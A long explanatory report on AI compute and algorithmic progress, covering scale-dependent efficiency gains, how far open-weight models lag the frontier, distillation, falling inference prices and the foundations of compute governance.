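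A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and training text as only C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that the two should grow about equally. The older rule wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more in larger ones.

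Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the compute frontier of 2025. They also added a twofold gain from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total gain in efficiency over an LSTM was about 21,400-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla correction contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

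### Who benefits when gains depend on scale

A developer that can only do small training runs gains little from such an invention. On these figures, switching to transformers multiplied effective compute by about six for a developer training with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and by more than 800 at the compute frontier of 2025. For the illustrative leader and follower of the previous section, with 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the leader's gain would be six times as large as the follower's. Their hundredfold gap in physical compute would become a gap of about six hundredfold in effective compute, measured relative to LSTMs.

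The result also changes what an annual rate of progress means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which developers switch to transformers in 2018, invent nothing else and simply train larger models until 2025. The usual methods would record steady algorithmic progress, because the transformers' advantage over LSTMs keeps growing, but a developer with a fixed budget would gain nothing after the first year. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own data. For a single series of models, they find that efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

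A scale-dependent invention therefore adds to the access effect once, when developers adopt it and the compute needed for an advanced capability drops sharply. That compute does not keep falling just because leaders train larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, if developers stopped adding compute, capability would eventually level off, however good the algorithms became.

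This finding is only as reliable as an extrapolation across more than five orders of magnitude of compute. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute the curves are extended to. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, an older type of AI chip. Developers have spent years learning to train large transformers but not large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively established, while Epoch AI gives it considerable weight but is reluctant to rely so heavily on one paper.

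The estimated total gain between 2012 and 2023 is fragile. The original version of the paper put it at 6,930 times, and the latest version puts it at 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, that figure would become 485 or 35,860. Over 11 years, however, those last two totals work out to about 1.8 and 2.6 times a year, which is a much narrower range. The direction of the effect is also more certain than its size, because the gap widened within the measured range and an earlier study of speech models found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

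### Better data as a rival explanation

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction can't explain the rapid fall since 2023, because by then every leading developer used transformers and knew about the correction. The models that MIRI compared therefore differed in other ways, and better training data is the most likely explanation for the fall.

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what researchers call algorithmic efficiency comes from training models on more suitable data. Meta's Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Alibaba's later Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of machine-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to improve the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that. Consistent with Millidge's argument,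 Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

*Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026) reports the most direct test so far. The experiment trained models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, well short of the factor of 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

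The balance could be different at the frontier. A large model has more capacity than a small one, so mediocre training text harms it less. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to train on the same pages many times. Many improvements to models were also valuable because they made huge training runs possible, and that benefit cannot show up in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the other hand, the experiment may understate the importance of data because it left out machine-generated data and material written by experts, both of which developers now use heavily.

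The experiment with LSTMs doesn't count against the data explanation either, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of web text. A model trained on carefully chosen mathematics problems might do no better at predicting ordinary web pages. The benefits of better data appear mainly in what a model can do. Better data could also explain why Mertens and colleagues found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where architecture alone should have helped least. Small models can learn from data that larger models have generated or selected.

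Progress appears slower for a much older capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small public project that matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests seven years later. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, a roughly 600-fold fall. By the author's rough breakdown, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, better learning algorithms for five, running the hardware more efficiently for 2.5 and better data for eight. Without the cheaper hardware, the fall is about a hundredfold, or a little less than twofold a year.

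The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and capabilities. Those based on small models and old capabilities put the fall at about 1.6 to 2 times a year. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress is similar, at 7.5-fold over less than two and a half years, or about 2.3 times a year. The much higher rates come from recent, stronger models whose developers could use reasoning training, expensive data and the outputs of other models. Epoch AI doubts that either scale or data fully accounts for the totals, but it thinks data better explains why capabilities rose over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. A yearly fall of about tenfold is therefore a reasonable guess for capabilities near the frontier, but it doesn't reliably indicate what someone with a few chips can gain by waiting.

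### How much compute it takes to discover an innovation

If finding better algorithms took enormous amounts of compute, a limit on compute would also slow the fall in compute requirements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two open models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and records the capacity of the hardware.

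The innovations varied enormously in how much compute they took to develop. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight GPUs. The Chinchilla work used about 10²³, more than 2,500 times as much. The innovation that used the most compute, training a model to predict several tokens at once, took almost four times more than Chinchilla. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. These were mostly ways to perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Some still required a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, one method of splitting a model across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, a high-end AI chip.

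Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed if their compute had been capped. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting its hardware to the capacity of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

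A simple count, however, treats all innovations as equally important. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total. The transformer would have fit easily within either cap, but the experiments behind the Chinchilla correction would have exceeded the limit on operations many times over. Researchers working only with small models would also have had trouble noticing the problem with the old rule, because it did little harm at that scale.

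The published experiments also understate the compute needed for discovery, because they omit failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Barnett's sample also excludes post-training and the private methods of the leading American companies. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went on work other than the final training runs of released models, which suggests that the omissions could be large. But discovery could require less compute than OpenAI used, since researchers under a cap would choose their experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas they could test with little compute.

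Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper, so discovery is becoming more expensive. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation of this kind will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level might slow progress, even though it would be far below the compute of a frontier training run.

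A cap on compute could also prevent developers from exploiting the algorithms they discover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that the opposite policy, restricting algorithmic research while leaving compute free, would fail, because developers could keep getting gains from existing algorithms by training larger models. Limiting compute would cut off those gains, even if researchers kept inventing new algorithms. Over time, though, it would also give researchers a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, and a compute cap does least to contain those algorithms.

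## How many developers are at the frontier in 2026, and how far behind are the rest?

Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest publicly available models in late 2026, and three other American developers had a similar amount of compute. The best open-weight models were roughly three to eight months behind, depending on the test and how strictly researchers defined catching up.

Strictly speaking, only the developer with the best model is at the frontier, so any larger count depends on how close a rival must be to qualify. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. On a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's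 survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### What the leaders spend

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing and the infrastructure behind it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about 23 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026.

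Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
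| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The largest median is less than three times the smallest, and several of the ranges overlap. Google and Meta are especially hard to rank because outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between frontier AI and the rest of their business.

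Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that these five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other uses such as recommendation systems and image generation.

Developers also don't always own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI built, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

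### How unequal the largest sites are

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile lists 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its *Colossus 2* profile lists 1,112,000. If both achieved 30% of their peak performance, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 17 days at Colossus 2 and about eight months at Horinger.

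The difference in money and electricity is smaller than the difference in compute. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, each about 18% of the $35.8 billion and 946 megawatts at the American site, Colossus 2. Huawei, which uses its own Ascend chips, therefore needs about 2.5 times as much money and power for each unit of compute.

The order of the largest American sites is less certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's power capacity at 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first. About one in five of these power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

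A site's size is also an imperfect guide to what any one developer can do. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, and a developer can use several sites at once.

### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method, which is to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

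These figures include time since release. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

Epoch AI averages the lag over a period instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on the ECI and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. This rule shortens the measured lag, because an open model counts as level if it beats the closed one in 5% of simulated comparisons that allow for measurement error. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the average to six months. That six-month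 estimate is closer in method to Raschka's figures, because neither allows for measurement error.

Mozilla reaches a similar number from METR's estimates of task length. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time it takes closed models to improve by that factor:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Even if the lag stayed constant, the gap in hours would keep widening as task lengths grew. But in Mozilla's fit, open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. Followers that learn largely from the leaders are unlikely to overtake them, so at least one of the trends probably won't last.

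The lag seems somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on two kinds of hacking task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. The longer test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as a model released nearly seven months before it. The long test is weaker evidence, according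 to AISI, which has fewer tasks of that kind and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

Researchers disagree about whether followers are getting faster. AISI found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests, while Epoch AI's general index shows it widening slightly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory makes an advance, such as reasoning models, and narrowing as others work out how it did so. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that open models took half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. But three eras give only two halvings, and the comparison ignores how far the leaders advanced while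 followers were catching up.

### Why the lag can look shorter than it is

The choice of benchmark can change the estimated lag by half a year. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests, which it had fixed in advance and some of which are not public. On those, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

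Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched a model released six months earlier. CAISI's results show that the size of the gap depends on the test.

| Test | Content | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
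| SWE-Bench Verified | Public software repairs | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public hacking puzzles | 71% | 39% | 32% |
| PortBench | Private test of rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 42% | 44% |

The two software tests make the most useful comparison. Both open models trail GPT-5.5 by six or seven points on the public test and by more than 30 on the private one. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. But a test being private can't fully explain the gap, since the gap is just as wide on the hacking puzzles, which are public. A test like GPQA Diamond may hide differences because every strong model scores close to full marks.

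Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that leading developers may have more capable models than the public can use, so comparing only public models can also understate the gap. In CAISI's test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the comparison, scored 41%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly released, scored 57%.

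Followers also finish their models before publishing them, so the error is the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's. If a leader holds a model back for four months and a follower for one, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of seven.

On the other hand, AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. On balance, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably more than three months behind in general capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, was significantly below the newest closed models on hacking tasks.

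### Few leaders, quick followers

The expensive-training argument correctly predicts that only a few heavy spenders lead. Its assumption that the capability stays with them is wrong, because even the longest of these lags is well under a year. The cheap-training argument is right that others can follow with modest compute, but following has not made them leaders.

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, shows how little compute a follower may need. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI against GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, six months of general progress would explain only a threefold reduction in compute. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, Moonshot either had unusually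 efficient methods or learned a good deal from other companies' models.

At the rental prices in the earlier Grok 4 illustration, a run of that size would cost about $8 million to $16 million. If final training runs account for the same share of research compute at Moonshot as at MiniMax and Z.ai, Moonshot's total research compute would cost between $35 million and $135 million. This very rough estimate suggests that a well-funded company could afford to follow the frontier, but most university groups could not.

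However, few companies have followed closely. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight releases that includes models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI for 2023 to 2025. The four entries for 2026, up to August, all come from Z.ai and Moonshot. Any such list is selective, but if compute had been the only barrier, cheaper training should have produced more close followers.

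### What else keeps the lead in few hands

The causes of concentration are hard to separate because money buys most of them. A company that can pay for chips can usually also pay for researchers and data, and a better model brings in revenue to buy more chips. But compute alone clearly doesn't determine how the leaders rank. Anthropic probably had less compute than OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, yet a year later it had the highest-scoring model on Raschka's index, although its spending has also grown faster than OpenAI's since then. This is compatible with Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, because they studied a period in which training compute grew thousands of times over, whereas the compute of the five companies here differs by at most about a factor of three.

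A frontier developer would have large expenses even if compute were free. Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending using press reports of the company's projections. Of about $9.7 billion, roughly $6.8 billion went on training and running models. The remaining $2.9 billion or so was far more than Z.ai's revenue for the year, which CAISI puts at $105 million.

**Capital** matters because developers have to pay for data centres before they earn anything from them. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Much of it was arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so lenders were relying on future sales. A follower with the same technical plan but a weaker reputation might not have been able to borrow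 the money.

Revenue from **customers** has since justified some of that confidence. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

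Followers do have users. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight. But these models earn less per request because their prices are low, and businesses seem to find them harder to deploy. In Mozilla's survey of software developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17% of respondents named poor performance as a challenge, while 27% named infrastructure costs and 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance. A follower could therefore match a leader's model without winning the leader's customers.

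**Economies of scale** make those customers more valuable. A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, and it can spread the cost of research over around a billion users. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's revenue would have to spend ten times the share of its revenue to match OpenAI's research budget.

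**Talent** is harder to measure, but Meta's behaviour suggests that a company can own plenty of chips and still lack the people to use them well. In 2025 it offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and promised industry-leading compute. By April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155 on the ECI, about three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta was also changing its research priorities and buying more compute, so how much the recruits contributed is unknown.

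Access to **data** also depends on money, but followers can avoid part of the cost through distillation. This may be one reason why data has been less of a barrier to reaching the frontier than to leading it.

Compute is probably a barrier for Chinese developers even if they raise as much money as their American rivals. The Horinger figures imply that Huawei pays about 2.5 times as much as SpaceXAI for the same computing power, so a Chinese company that relied on Huawei's chips would get much less computing power for the same money.

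The leaders' ability to outspend everyone else also has a physical limit. In an Epoch AI example, two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their combined share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. From then on, they could add compute only about as fast as the world could build chips and data centres, however much money they raised.

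## Once a model has been trained, who can copy and run it?

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing and run a copy on a few chips. But running millions of copies, or letting one copy work for a long time on each problem, takes a lot of hardware.

### Why running is so much cheaper than training

According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable hard drive.

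Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that a company serving the model stores each parameter in half a byte, so the file takes up 500 gigabytes. Each of the 72 connected chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack has about 186 gigabytes of fast memory, so three chips can hold the model.

The gap in operations is far wider. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token it reads or writes, and each parameter used takes one multiplication and one addition. A request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, not counting those that relate the tokens to one another. Training its predecessor K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to answer roughly ten billion such requests.

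*The Closing Window* argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may have no way to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has.

### How a capability reaches other developers

The most direct way for others to get a trained model is for its developer to publish the weights. Anyone can then copy the whole model without paying to train it, though so far the best published models have been some months behind the best closed ones.

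People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples or tasks. This can add a lot of capability for little compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into its first reasoning model, o1, with less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, although part of the gain came from the extra compute o1 used to answer each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

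OpenAI and DeepSeek were improving their own models, but an outsider could train a model with published weights in the same way. At the rental prices used earlier for Grok 4, a reinforcement learning run like DeepSeek's would cost very roughly $1 million to $2 million, or more if the outsider used the chips less efficiently. A mid-sized company could afford that. It would still need a strong model to start from, and small runs may not keep it close to the frontier, because leading developers have greatly increased their spending on reasoning training.

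Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, although having them helps. In its classic form, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's logits, the scores used to calculate how likely each possible next token is. DistilBERT, an early demonstration, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% doesn't include training BERT itself or running it to produce the logits.

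Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it writes, so they train a student model on that text instead. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI, generating this kind of data used about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, an unusually large share.

Some developers may distill other companies' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and common, and that leading developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects that these companies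 broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models learned. But the teacher's side of distillation seems to take little compute. If each exchange were 9,000 tokens long, 16 million of them with a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would take about 10²² FLOP, less than 0.2% of the compute used to train K2.5. Claude may be much larger, but even ten times as much compute would be less than 2% of what K2.5's training took.

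Distillation works only if the follower can query the leader's model. If the leaders kept their strongest models for internal use, outsiders would have to steal the weights, develop the capability themselves or wait.

### How fast the price of use is falling

Most people who use a model never handle its weights and instead pay a company to run it, usually by the token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year.

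They collected archived token prices from April 2024 onwards, taking the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model had used on each benchmark. This matters for reasoning models, which may charge little per token but write many more of them. The researchers then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted the equation

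ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂t,

where s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The middle term accounts for the fact that better scores cost more. What remains is the change over time at a constant score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

The result is most certain for science questions and competition mathematics. For software repairs, the researchers had only 21 price points, and the uncertainty range includes the possibility that prices did not fall. When they included all models instead of only the best-value ones, prices fell almost half as fast.

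Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can offer these models, so they should sell for close to what they cost to run. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

More recently, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score is falling even faster, by 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

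Both studies found that the newest capabilities get cheaper fastest. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from developers losing that premium, not from models needing less compute. Customers pay less either way, and someone who can't afford a new capability may have to wait only a few months until they can.

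The price of completing a task with AI may not have fallen at all. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, the price per token roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than token prices fell. Zhu's result probably differs from that of Gundlach and colleagues because they followed the best-value models at each benchmark score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu also found that the estimated rate of price decline depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline rate of 0.73.

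An old capability soon becomes cheap, whatever the exact rate, but the best one available stays expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running the benchmarks had stayed flat or risen because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Testing some models on the software benchmark cost thousands of dollars.

### Why hardware still matters when the weights are free

Large operators can run the same model more cheaply than small ones. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory to write each new token, but one reading serves every user whose answer is in progress. In Epoch AI's simplified model of Kimi K2.6, a 72-chip rack serving about 870 people at once produces six times as many tokens as the same rack serving 100. Beyond about 870 users, the chips' calculating speed becomes the limit, and adding users no longer increases output. Without a company's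 steady stream of customers, a person running a private copy pays for chips that sit idle most of the time while the weights are read from memory.

The number of chips limits how many copies anyone can run. Epoch AI used a model calibrated against 111 real tests to estimate how fast all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate text if they ran nothing but Kimi K2.6. These roughly 3.4 million chips had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column below converts the estimates into the number of chips needed for a million simultaneous sessions, each generating 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed.

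| Input per request | Output of all 3.4 million chips | Chips for a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | About 6,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second | About 20,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second | About 240,000 |

AI agents that work through a large software project typically process long inputs. On these figures, running a million such agents takes more chips than training a frontier model. Someone who downloads the weights can run a few such agents, but only those who own very large data centres or can afford to rent them can run a million.

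The supply of computing power for running models may not keep up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens used has been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much of the growth in token use comes from small models. If the comparison holds, large models will become more expensive to use, and everyday users will move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly.

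More recent data show faster growth in supply, though still well below tenfold. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured capacity for running agents, taking account of memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second. Computing power alone rose 2.6-fold. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips, on the same open-weight model. NVIDIA's own figure probably reflects a favourable case, but owners of the newest hardware clearly gain more capacity than operations per second alone would suggest.

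That hardware is unevenly distributed. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once using DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each country's share of those chips were the same, the United States could run about 1.4 billion agents and China about 190 million, even though the model is Chinese and its weights are free to both. Companies can rent chips abroad, so a chip's location is only a rough guide to who would control the agents running on it.

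With today's most capable models, the same chips could run only tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Even the low end of that range would provide as many working hours as 140 million full-time employees, because agents can work day and night. Li and Bye stress that this comparison covers hours, not the quality of the work, and that delays in building data centres could keep the number of agents lower.

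More hardware can also make a single copy more capable. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and selects the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this sometimes costs as much as a small training run. For example, OpenAI reportedly spent about $3,000 per task running a model that achieved a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Two organisations with identical weights may therefore have different capabilities if only one can afford the extra computation.

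None of this protects much against damage that a single copy of a model can do. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

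## What does compute governance need to be true, and what erodes it?

Compute governance can work only if authorities can find and count AI chips and dangerous models require a lot of them. In 2026, authorities could still find most of the world's AI computing power because it sits in relatively few large data centres. But a given capability takes less compute every year, which weakens some rules much more than others.

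### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other things that go into AI.

Large collections of chips are detectable. A leading data centre can cover as much ground as several football fields, and it needs cooling equipment, permits and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, an example Sastry and colleagues gave in 2024, would draw about 25 megawatts. The largest sites of 2026 have roughly forty times that capacity. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what runs inside it. To learn that, regulators need its owner to monitor customers' work, distinguish AI from other computing and report the results, which raises privacy concerns.

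Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a chip busy with one job can't do another. Published ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

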